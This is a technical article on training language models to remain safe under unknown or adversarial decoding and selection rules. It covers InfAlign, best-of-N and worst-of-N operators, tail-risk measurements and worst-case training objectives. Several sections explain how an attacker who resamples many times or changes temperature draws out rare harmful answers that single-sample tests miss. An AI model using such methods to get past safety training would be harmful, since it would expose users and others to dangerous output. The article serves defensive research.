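# Training language models to stay aligned under unknown or adversarial decoding and selection

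## Models, decoding and selection

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people judge helpful and safe, which is called alignment training. A separate rule turns the model's probabilities into the one response a user sees, for example by always taking the most likely next word, or by drawing several responses and keeping the best. The safety of that response depends on both the model and the rule. The developer may not know the rule during training, or someone may choose it to elicit harmful answers. The goal is therefore to train a model that behaves well under any of these rules.

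### The policy and its training

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response y:

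π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

This distribution over responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Aboulalaâ warns against the common claim that a model predicts the "next best word". The model outputs the entire distribution, and choosing one word from it is a separate decision.

Alignment training also needs a measure of quality. The reward r(x, y) is a number for each response, usually the output of a second model that developers have trained on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Training raises the average reward but charges a price for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before alignment training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, state the standard problem as

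maximize over π:  E_{y∼π(·|x)}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the average reward of a response drawn from π. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how much π differs from π_ref and equals the sum over all responses of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies are the same. The number β > 0 sets how heavily this difference is penalized, and the penalty is meant to preserve the abilities the model had before.

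This problem has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Ideal training therefore multiplies every reference probability by a positive factor and rescales, so a harmful response becomes rarer but never impossible. Suppose the reference policy answers a dangerous request harmfully 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, a refusal has reward 1 and a harmful answer 0, and β is 0.25. Refusals are then multiplied by e⁴, about 55, and after rescaling the harmful share falls to 0.46%. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the figure is illustrative, but one should expect a small remainder like this.

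### From probabilities to one response

Decoding is the step that picks tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0.

Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at every step, here always a. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A temperature τ adjusts the draw by dividing every score by τ before the conversion, so that token v gets a probability proportional to exp(score of v / τ). Low temperatures favor the leading token and high ones even things out. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. For the three tokens, the rules give these probabilities:

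| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Sampling, τ = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Sampling, τ = 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Sampling, τ = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Temperature raises or lowers the probability of c but never makes it zero, while top-p sets it to zero. Aboulalaâ explains that deployed systems usually cut off the tail of implausible tokens because sampling from it even once can affect the rest of the response. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain one, and the model conditions everything afterwards on that mistake.

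The greedy response is not necessarily the model's most probable response, because greedy decoding maximizes the probability of each token in turn, not of the whole response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, A leads to two equally likely endings, and B leads to a single ending with probability 0.9. The greedy response then has probability 0.30, while the response through B has probability 0.36. The greedy response is also not typical of sampled responses. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step; sampling produces ten greedy tokens in a row with probability 0.45^10, or about once in 2,900 draws.

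Selection comes after decoding and works on whole responses. Suppose a system draws four responses, with rewards 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Best-of-N, with N = 4, returns the response with reward 0.9, and worst-of-N returns the one with reward 0.2. Balashankar and colleagues use worst-of-N as a convenient model of an attacker who keeps asking until they get an answer that suits them. Majority vote returns the most common final answer, so if four attempts at a sum end in 12, 12, 15 and 9, the system returns 12.

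A suitable selection rule depends on what is available to check answers. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes systems that use automatic verifiers, such as unit tests for code or proof checkers for mathematics, and fall back on a reward model or a majority vote where no verifier exists. A majority vote can make an answer almost certain to be selected even if it is only modestly more likely than its rivals. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives the example of a correct answer with probability 0.35 whose strongest rival has probability 0.1. Most single draws are wrong, but the correct answer will usually win the vote.

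### Inference procedures as operators

Decoding and selection combine freely. A company might sample at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95, draw four responses and return the one with the highest reward. Balashankar and colleagues describe any such chain as a single map T, which takes one distribution over responses and returns another:

π(·|x)  →  T_π(·|x)

The left side is the policy that training produces, and the right side is the distribution of outputs the user receives. An inference procedure is any such operator T. Plain sampling at temperature 1 is the identity operator.

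For some procedures T has a simple formula. Ousherovitch and Tewari write P_<(y) for the probability of drawing a response with a lower reward than y. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N delivers y with probability

( P_<(y) + π(y|x) )^N − P_<(y)^N

The first power is the chance that none of the N draws has a higher reward than y. The second subtracts the cases in which every draw has a lower reward than y. For the response with the lowest reward, P_< is zero, so best-of-N changes its probability from p to p^N. Worst-of-N changes it from p to 1 − (1 − p)^N. Pass@k, the standard measure of whether at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, has the same form as worst-of-N, with p as the chance of a correct answer.

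The value of a policy under a procedure is the average reward of a response drawn from T_π. Balashankar and colleagues use a relative measure, the win rate against the reference policy, which matters for training on one known procedure. A small change in π can change this value a lot or not at all. Under greedy decoding, the delivered text can change completely if two leading tokens with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 trade places, while a drop in the leading token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 may have no effect.

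### A rare harmful answer

In this example, a policy answers a particular request harmfully on 0.5% of draws and refuses on the rest. We assume that the greedy response is a refusal, the reward ranks refusals above harmful answers, and draws are independent.

| Procedure | Chance of delivering a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| One sample | 0.5% |
| Best-of-4 | less than one in a billion |
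| Worst-of-4 | 2.0% |
| Worst-of-100 | 1 − 0.995^100, about 39% |
| Worst-of-1,000 | 99.3% |

The policy is the same in every row. A tester who uses greedy decoding will call the model safe, and a tester who draws one sample will do so 199 times out of 200. A tester needs about 600 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

The table omits top-p sampling because its effect cannot be determined from the 0.5% figure. If every harmful answer begins with one rare token, top-p may prevent those answers by discarding that token, but it will not prevent them if they branch off gradually through tokens that are each fairly likely.

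*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured the same effect on real models. Five small open-weight models received 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks. Each model gave one greedy response and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 per request, and an automated judge scored every response. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% over 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so a greedy test can also fail to show which of two models is safer.

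Judge errors could account for some of the rise in the larger percentages. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would mark more than half of requests as failures even if every response were harmless. But such errors are unlikely to explain all of the rise, since the same judge left over 80% of requests unflagged for Olmo-3-7B.

Nobody has to be selecting for rare answers to matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, and each receives one sampled response, the behavior appears at least once with probability

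1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If the probabilities are equal, this is the worst-of-N formula again, applied to many users' requests instead of one persistent attacker's. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model receiving a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, gives one harmful answer a day on average.

### Known, unknown and adversarial procedures

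The options for handling T in training depend on how much the trainer knows about T and on whether the trainer or whoever chooses T acts last. Sometimes the trainer knows T. For example, a developer that will always serve its model through best-of-4 can train for best-of-4.

Often the trainer knows only a set that contains T, such as every temperature from 0 to 1 combined with one to sixteen samples, because customers will choose settings for their own purposes. Those customers are not working against the developer, so the developer could reasonably weight the settings by how often people use them, which records of past use may show.

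An opponent chooses T after seeing the model. He can try many procedures and keep the one that produces the most harm, so his choice depends on π, and past frequencies are a poor guide to it. If training removes the harmful answers only at low temperatures, he raises the temperature. The worst-case objective prepares the model for the worst procedure in the set. This may be more caution than a merely unknown T calls for, but an opponent will choose a procedure at or near the worst one. His access limits which procedures he can use.

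In practice, several parties share the choice. Developers that serve their own models have recently taken control of much of the decoding. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k (a rule that keeps only the k likeliest tokens). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a similar restriction for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, while a November entry shows that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts such settings. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation fixes temperature at 1.0, top-p at 0.95 and the number of responses per request at one, and its *Models overview* adds that any other value returns an error.

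But Moonshot has also published Kimi K3's weights, so other companies can run the model under their own rules. NVIDIA's *Request response from the model*, the reference page for its hosted copy, lets the caller choose any temperature from 0 to 1 and recommends 1.0. People who run weights on their own machines have even more freedom. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* page, a guide to running an earlier Moonshot model with the SGLang serving software, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for one mode and 0.6 for another, but users don't have to follow it. When Moonshot trained Kimi K3, it could know the decoding rule for its own service but not the rules others would use.

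Even a developer that fixes every decoding setting controls only part of T. A user who dislikes an answer can ask again and keep the version he prefers, which is best-of-N selection by his own preferences. An attacker can do the same a thousand times with a script, and the limit of one response per request hardly slows him down. Rate limits and account bans make this harder on a hosted service. With downloaded weights, the attacker pays only for computing time and also chooses the decoding rule.

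## Training for one known inference procedure

A developer who knows the inference procedure T can train for the responses that T delivers instead of single draws from the policy. The most general such method is InfAlign (Balashankar et al., ICML 2025). Hedging against several procedures starts from the same objective, with more than one T.

### Calibrated reward and inference-time win rate

A reward model's raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, because a score that is excellent for one prompt may be mediocre for another. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. They therefore use the rank itself. The calibrated reward u of a response y is the share of reference-policy responses to the same prompt that y beats, with ties counting as half:

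u(x, y) = P( r(x, z) < r(x, y) ) + ½ · P( r(x, z) = r(x, y) ),  where z is drawn from π_ref(·|x)

Calibration keeps the order of responses, and applying any increasing function to the reward leaves u unchanged. If ties are negligible, responses from the reference policy have values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, since a tenth of them must rank in the bottom tenth, and so on. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same property to compute the constant that makes the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one. This constant normally requires a sum over all possible responses, but with calibrated rewards it is β(e^(1/β) − 1).

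The win rate of a policy is the chance that one of its responses beats one from the reference policy, which equals its average calibrated reward. The inference-time win rate W_T(π) applies T to both policies first. For best-of-4, each policy draws four responses and submits its best. InfAlign then solves

maximize over π:  W_T(π) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The penalty applies to π, not T_π. An attacker may run worst-of-N on a model that everyone else uses normally, so the policy itself has to keep its general abilities.

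The best policy depends on T. Two example policies, one top-heavy and one trimmed, each have a KL divergence from the reference policy between 0.10 and 0.11. The top-heavy policy gives responses from the top tenth of responses 26% of the time instead of 10%. The trimmed policy never gives a response from the bottom tenth. Both otherwise keep the reference policy's proportions.

| Policy | Win rate, one sample | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
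|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top-heavy | 58% | 69% | 56% |
| Trimmed | 55% | 53% | 67% |

Removing bottom-tenth responses helps a great deal under worst-of-4, where the reference policy delivers one 34% of the time, but it barely helps under best-of-4, which almost never delivers one.

Win rate is a relative measure, so a trained policy whose worst answer is very harmful still wins if the reference policy's worst answer is slightly more harmful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, nevertheless favor win rate over average reward because it more closely matches how developers train and evaluate reward models. They also show that best-of-N is still open to reward hacking under this measure, meaning it can select responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

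### A transformed reward for any procedure

Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any T there is a transformed reward R for which ordinary KL-penalized training produces the InfAlign optimum. The proof uses the exact solution of ordinary training, a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β). If π* is the InfAlign optimum, one can set

R(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

and ordinary training returns π*. So existing training software is enough once R is known. But this formula does not help anyone find R, because it contains the policy that training is supposed to produce.

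A second result is more informative. If T_π changes smoothly with π, the optimal policy and its reward must satisfy two equations:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y)/β )

R(x, y) = ∂W_T(π) / ∂π(y|x), evaluated at π = π*

The reward for y is thus the rate at which the inference-time win rate rises as the policy gives y more probability. Written out, it is

R(x, y) = Σ_z u_T(x, z) · ∂T_π(z|x) / ∂π(y|x)

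where u_T(x, z) is the share of the responses delivered by T_π_ref that z beats. For plain sampling, changing the probability of y affects only how often the user receives y, and the sum reduces to the ordinary calibrated reward. With best-of-4, extra probability on a mediocre response has little effect, because the selection step seldom picks it. Greedy decoding does not meet the smoothness condition, because its output can change abruptly.

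The equations are coupled because π* depends on R and R depends on π*. One could start with a guess and update π* and R in turn, but each update of R requires summing over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. It is also unclear whether these updates would converge to the optimum.

### The densities for best-of-N and worst-of-N

The problem becomes much smaller for procedures that select by rank. Let C_π(y) be the share of the policy's own responses that y beats. This differs from u, which compares y with responses from the reference policy. Assume that ties are negligible and that any single response is very unlikely.

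Best-of-N delivers y when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all have lower rewards. There are N positions for y, the chance of drawing it is π(y|x), and the chance that the others all rank lower is C_π(y)^(N−1). For worst-of-N the others must all rank higher. This gives

best-of-N:  T_π(y|x) = N · π(y|x) · C_π(y)^(N−1)

worst-of-N:  T_π(y|x) = N · π(y|x) · (1 − C_π(y))^(N−1)

Best-of-4 makes the policy's top response four times as likely as in a single draw, its median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 0.004 times as likely. Worst-of-4 applies the same factors with the ranking reversed.

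Because these procedures depend only on rank, Balashankar and colleagues can replace the language model with a very simple one whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1. The reference policy draws them evenly, and the reward is the number itself. Training on a transformed reward Φ(u) produces a policy with density f(u) proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β). If F(u) is the probability that this policy draws a number below u, its win rates are

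best-of-N:  1 − N ∫₀¹ F(u)^N · u^(N−1) du

worst-of-N:  N ∫₀¹ (1 − F(u))^N · (1 − u)^(N−1) du

The same formulas give the percentages for the top-heavy and trimmed policies above. They don't depend on the actual language model or reward model, so a developer can use them to compare transformations before training, then train only with the most promising one.

### Why exponential transformations work

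Moving a little probability to rank u raises F nowhere below u, and it changes the win rate only through ranks above u. Differentiating the formulas accordingly gives the ideal transformations:

best-of-N:  Φ(u) = −N² ∫_u^1 F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv

worst-of-N:  Φ(u) = −N² ∫_u^1 (1 − F(v))^(N−1) · (1 − v)^(N−1) dv

The slope of Φ at a given rank measures how much the reward rises for a slightly better response. While the policy is still close to the reference policy, F(u) is roughly u, so the slope for best-of-4 is about 16u⁶. This is 16 at the top, 8.5 at u = 0.9 and 0.25 at the median, so training should reward improvements almost only among the best responses. For worst-of-4, the slope is about 16(1 − u)⁶, which is large only near the bottom.

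Exponential functions have nearly these shapes. The table shows exp(10u) divided by its highest value. This scaling changes nothing if the developer divides β by the same number.

| Calibrated reward u | exp(10u), rescaled | −exp(−10u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | −0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Under exp(10u), moving from the bottom to the median adds less than 1% of the available reward, while moving from u = 0.9 to the top adds 63%. Under −exp(−10u), moving from the bottom to u = 0.1 adds 63%, and moving from the median to the top adds almost nothing.

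Because F depends on Φ, Balashankar and colleagues found the ideal transformations by updating the two in turn until they stopped changing, which is easy in one dimension. They compared these with simpler functions. For best-of-4, exp(10u) did almost as well as the ideal transformation, as did −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4. For N = 2, the gentler exp(5u) and −exp(−5u) were nearly ideal. The untransformed calibrated reward, which is optimal for single samples, and log u both did worse in every case. Log u still beat the untransformed reward for worst-of-N, as one would expect, because the logarithm is steepest near zero.

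### The practical method

In practice, the developer first calibrates the reward by drawing K = 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and scoring them with the reward model. During training, the calibrated reward of a new response is the share of those 100 that score lower. The developer applies the chosen transformation to this share and runs ordinary KL-penalized training on the result. Balashankar and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Calibration is done once per prompt and took about 29% of total training time in their experiments.

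With 100 samples, the paper's error bound gives a 95% chance that the estimated ranks of all responses to a prompt are within 0.14 of the true values. This may be accurate enough for worst-of-4, where the delivered response ranks on average at the 20th percentile of the policy's responses, but it is too coarse for an attacker who draws a thousand responses and keeps one from roughly the bottom 0.1%. If the reference policy answers a request harmfully on 0.5% of draws, 100 samples will contain no harmful answer about 61% of the time. A harmful answer and a merely poor one may then both get a calibrated reward of zero, so training would not treat the harmful one as worse.

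Calibrated reward models may also be less easily misled by spurious cues. Balashankar and colleagues added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data, then tested the model on pairs where the other response had the phrase. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. Exact calibration cannot change which of two responses to the same prompt ranks higher, so this advantage probably comes from how the researchers trained the calibrated models.

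### Experiments with PaLM 2

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model both came from PaLM-2 S, a Google model from 2023, and the larger PaLM-2 M judged the responses. They trained each method with several values of β and compared win rates at similar KL divergence. The baselines were ordinary training with uncalibrated rewards and three published methods designed to improve the single-sample win rate (IPO, BonBon and BOND).

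| Task | Procedure | Gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Best-of-4 | up to 3% |
| Reddit summaries | Best-of-4 | up to 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Worst-of-4 | up to 5% |

Of the tested transformations, exp(10u) worked best for best-of-4 and −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4, as the one-dimensional calculation predicted. The best-of-N gains were larger at N = 32. With no inference procedure, calibration alone improved the win rate on both dialogue tasks and matched the best baseline on summaries.

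The match between calculation and experiment is good evidence that the theory describes real training. The size of the gains is less certain, because the percentages are maxima rather than averages, and the judge agreed with human preferences on only 76% to 78% of pairs. Human raters agree with each other about as often, but a judge from the same model family as the reward model may share its errors. The harmlessness result covers only an attacker who resamples, not one who writes prompts designed to break the model.

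### Estimating the derivative during training

This shortcut works only for a single reward function, a win-rate objective and a procedure that selects by rank. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) removes these restrictions by estimating the derivative from samples. Its method builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each training step draws eight responses from the current policy, estimates how much the delivered result would improve if each response were more probable, and uses that estimate as the reward. In effect, the method alternates between the two coupled equations, using eight responses in place of all possible ones.

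For best-of-N, this process provably approaches the optimum, up to an error that depends on how well the samples represent the policy and how accurately each training step is solved. The proof uses the fact that an equal mixture of two policies has at least the average of their values, because the selection step can take the better draws. This ensures that any local optimum is also a global one. With worst-of-N, the mixture has at most the average value, so training can stop at a local optimum that is not the best. The algorithm still runs, but the proof does not apply, which is a drawback for safety, where worst-of-N is the case of interest.

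The guarantee for best-of-N is also loose at practical sample sizes. For best-of-4 with eight samples, the paper's bound on the estimation error is larger than any possible error. The evidence for using so few samples therefore comes from the experiments, where the method worked even for best-of-16.

### Fine-tuning directly for best-of-N

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong. The system draws N responses, and a verifier, a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, selects one. Training maximizes the true reward of the selected response. Because the verifier's score can differ from the true reward, the policy can learn to produce sets of responses from which an imperfect verifier tends to select a good one.

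The difficulty is that training adjusts a model's weights by small amounts and needs to know how each adjustment changes the result. The choice of a maximum does not respond gradually: a small change in the scores has no effect until the top two responses trade places. Chow and colleagues therefore approximate the best-of-N distribution with a smooth formula:

T_π(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( λ_N · C_π(y) )

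Here λ_N is a constant that grows with N. The formula favors high-ranking responses, as the exact density does, and differentiating it gives a two-part training rule. If the selected response has a higher true reward than the average for that prompt, training raises its probability and lowers the probability of responses the verifier would have ranked above it, since those could displace it. If its true reward is below average, both adjustments reverse.

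When the verifier is always right and each answer is simply correct or incorrect, no approximation is necessary. If a single attempt fails with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − p^N. A small increase in the single-attempt success rate raises the best-of-N success rate by N · p^(N−1) times that increase. For N = 32, this factor is about 23 when p = 0.99 and about 0.000000015 when p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it will almost certainly solve within N attempts. One version of the method learns only from correct responses and gives each a weight of N · p^(N−1) · (1 − p) / (1 − p^N), which stays between 0 and 1 and is highest for the hardest problems.

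Training that used the verifier to select responses raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 26.8% to 30.8% on the MATH benchmark, or 20 more problems out of 500. Selecting with the true reward instead raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Training for single attempts can thus make a model worse at repeated ones, probably because it reduces the variety of the model's responses.

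Balashankar and colleagues object that this approach has no KL penalty, so its ideal solution could sacrifice the model's other abilities. That is true of the main objective, but in their training runs Chow and colleagues penalized KL divergence from a slowly updated copy of the policy. This penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually get from the reference policy.

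Other work extends direct training to more procedures. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers pass@k and majority vote, and *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimate for best-of-N with continuous rewards. Ousherovitch and Tewari reweight ordinary training to suit a chosen procedure. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gradient that averages over successful attempts only.

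### When the deployed procedure differs

A method that assumes a known T is fragile if small changes in T undo its benefits. Balashankar and colleagues tested for this in helpful dialogue, using best-of-N with N = 2, 4 and 32. As expected, exp(5u) did better than exp(10u) for best-of-2, and exp(10u) did better for best-of-4, but both beat the baselines at all three values of N. Exponential transformations also beat the baselines under a procedure that draws up to 32 responses, stopping when one reaches the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards.

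Chow and colleagues found similar transfer. Their model trained with the verifier for best-of-32 improved at every N from 1 to 32, and its single-attempt accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. It was trained at temperature 1.0 but also beat the original model at 0.1 and 1.5. Changing the selector mattered more. Models trained with the true reward as selector gained much less when the learned verifier chose their answers, and the model trained with the verifier barely improved on pass@32. The selector is part of T, so knowing N alone is not enough.

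The gains may not carry over to single samples either. Takakura and colleagues trained a model to serve two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, with best-of-4 selecting for whichever goal applied. Their model offered better combinations of the two than an ordinarily trained model with best-of-4, but not with a single response.

Each of these procedures either favors high-reward responses or draws a single response. None of the experiments trained a policy for best-of-N and then deployed it under worst-of-N. The InfAlign experiments don't provide even indirect evidence about this mismatch, because they used best-of-N for helpfulness and summaries and worst-of-N for harmlessness.

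The one-dimensional model suggests that if the reward stayed the same, the worst-of-N win rate could not fall below 50%, because any increasing transformation shifts probability toward better responses. The gain may be small, however. Under worst-of-4, the top-heavy policy reached a win rate of only 56%, compared with 67% for the trimmed policy.

In practice, the developer and the attacker may rank responses by different rewards, and then even the 50% floor no longer holds. Suppose a developer trains for best-of-4 with a reward for helpfulness, and an attacker selects the most harmful of his draws. A detailed answer to a dangerous request could rank near the top for helpfulness and near the bottom for harmlessness. Training would then raise the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

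## Training for the worst case over a set of procedures

A trainer who does not know which inference procedure people will apply can hedge against a whole set of them. Call this uncertainty set U. The objective is

maximize over π:  min_{T in U} V(T_π) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

V(T_π) is the value of the responses T returns. The trainer finds each candidate policy's lowest value over U, subtracts the KL penalty, and chooses the candidate with the highest result. If U contains only best-of-4 and V is the win rate, this max-min objective is InfAlign for best-of-4. The penalty is outside the minimum because it applies to the policy and is the same for every T. Most examples below omit it to shorten the arithmetic.

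### Who moves first and what the opponent knows

In this formula the trainer commits to a policy and the opponent then picks T. That is the usual order in practice, since people can only draw responses from a model that already exists. The order can matter a great deal. Suppose users keep the most helpful of four responses, attackers keep the most harmful of four, and the trainer has three candidate policies:

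| Policy | Helpfulness to users | Safety under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A trainer who moves first can guarantee 0.5 by choosing the moderate policy. A trainer who chose after seeing the procedure would use the permissive policy for users and the strict one for attackers, and would get 0.8 either way. Moving first never gives the trainer more than moving second. Under some conditions the two orders give the same value, and the solution is then an equilibrium.

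An attacker gains more if he can change procedures between requests. Suppose a policy refuses one harmful request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4, each answer is a single token, and the set contains greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, the policy refuses the first request and gives a harmful answer to the second, so the average refusal rate is 50%. Under sampling, it is 65%. An attacker who must use one procedure for both requests will choose greedy decoding, but one who can switch will sample on the first and decode greedily on the second, which lowers the rate to 45%. To train against an attacker who can switch, the trainer has to take the minimum refusal rate over the procedures separately for each prompt. If a company fixes one procedure for all its traffic, taking the minimum of the average rate is enough.

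Worst-of-N also assumes that the attacker can tell which response is the most harmful. Someone who asks for technical instructions he cannot check may do little better than pick at random. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) makes a similarly pessimistic assumption about an AI adviser that may be misaligned. In its example, 40% of patients need a treatment, and the designer gains 1 for each correct treatment and loses 1 for each wrong one. Without the adviser, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. Giving the adviser data that split the patients into groups of 40% and 60% can raise the average payoff to 0.4 or lower it to −0.6. The −0.6 payoff requires an adviser that knows exactly who needs treatment and steers the designer to the wrong group. Fudenberg and Liang therefore also study designers who weight both the best and worst cases instead of only the worst.

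### How large to make the set

The set U needs to include the procedures that attackers will use, but if it is too large, the worst-case value no longer helps the trainer choose between policies. Suppose U contains worst-of-N for every N. A language model gives every response some probability, so with enough draws any policy will produce the worst possible response. All policies then have the same worst-case value and differ only in their KL penalty, so the best choice is the reference policy with no alignment training.

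The trainer can avoid this by capping the number of draws at some M. Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 0.5% to 0.005% per draw. Under worst-of-1,000, the attacker's chance of getting one falls from 99.3% to 4.9%. Under worst-of-100,000, it is still 99.3% after training. If M is far above the number of draws attackers can make, a hundredfold improvement barely changes the worst-case result, so the trainer should base M on rate limits and computing costs.

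### When hedging reduces to a single procedure

With absolute reward, training for the worst case over some large sets of procedures reduces to training for a single one. An extra draw can only lower the minimum reward or leave it unchanged, so a policy's value under worst-of-N never rises as N grows. Its lowest value over all N up to M is therefore its value under worst-of-M, and training for the worst case over this set means training for worst-of-M. Under best-of-N, a policy's value never falls as N grows, so the worst case over N from 1 to M is N = 1, and ordinary training for single draws is enough. The same is true of pass@k, where the worst case is pass@1.

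A set that contains both best-of-N and worst-of-N also reduces to worst-of-M if users and attackers rank responses by the same reward. If they use different rewards, as in the table above, the worst procedure depends on the policy. It is attack for the permissive policy and ordinary use for the strict one. The worst temperature can also vary. In the example with two requests, the worst setting was sampling for one request and greedy decoding for the other.

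This shortcut also fails for win rate, because the reference policy has to go through the same procedure. For the top-heavy and trimmed policies from the previous section, the formulas of Balashankar and colleagues yield these win rates under worst-of-N:

| N | Top-heavy | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 56.4% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 67.2% |

The trimmed policy's win rate rises with N because the reference policy becomes more likely to deliver a response from its bottom tenth, which the trimmed policy never does. A trainer preparing only for worst-of-4 would choose the trimmed policy, which has a much higher win rate there. A trainer maximizing the lowest win rate over N from 1 to 4 would choose the top-heavy policy, whose lowest win rate is 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for the trimmed policy. The difference is small, but it shows that when value means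 win rate, training only for the largest N can miss the policy with the best worst case over the whole range.

Absolute reward seems the better measure for safety, since a policy can have a high win rate and still give very harmful answers. But win rate adjusts for how difficult each procedure is. Under worst-of-100, every policy gets low rewards, and comparing with the reference policy shows how much of that the trainer could have avoided.

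### A safe policy and a gamble

Variety in responses helps users who keep the best of several, but it also helps attackers who keep the worst. Policy S always earns a reward of 0.3, while policy G earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. Under best-of-4, G earns 0 only if all four draws fail, so its value is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375. Under worst-of-4, G earns 1 only if all four draws succeed, so its value is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, which is lower than S's 0.3.

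| Procedure | Value of S | Value of G | Regret of S | Regret of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.3 | 0.9375 | 0.6375 | 0 |
| Worst-of-4 | 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2375 |

A max-min trainer chooses S, whose lowest value is 0.3 instead of 0.0625. The last two columns give the regret, which is the gap between a policy's value under a procedure and the best value attainable under that procedure:

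regret(π, T) = max_{π′} V(T_π′) − V(T_π)

A trainer who minimizes the largest regret chooses G, because G falls short of the best policy by at most 0.2375, while S can fall short by 0.6375. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion to a policy that must work in several possible environments.

The two criteria also differ if the trainer can mix the policies. Under max-min, pure S is still best because adding any amount of G lowers the value under worst-of-4. Under minimax regret, the best mixture draws from G about 45% of the time and reduces the largest regret to 0.19. This mixture has a value of 0.75 under best-of-4 and 0.11 under worst-of-4.

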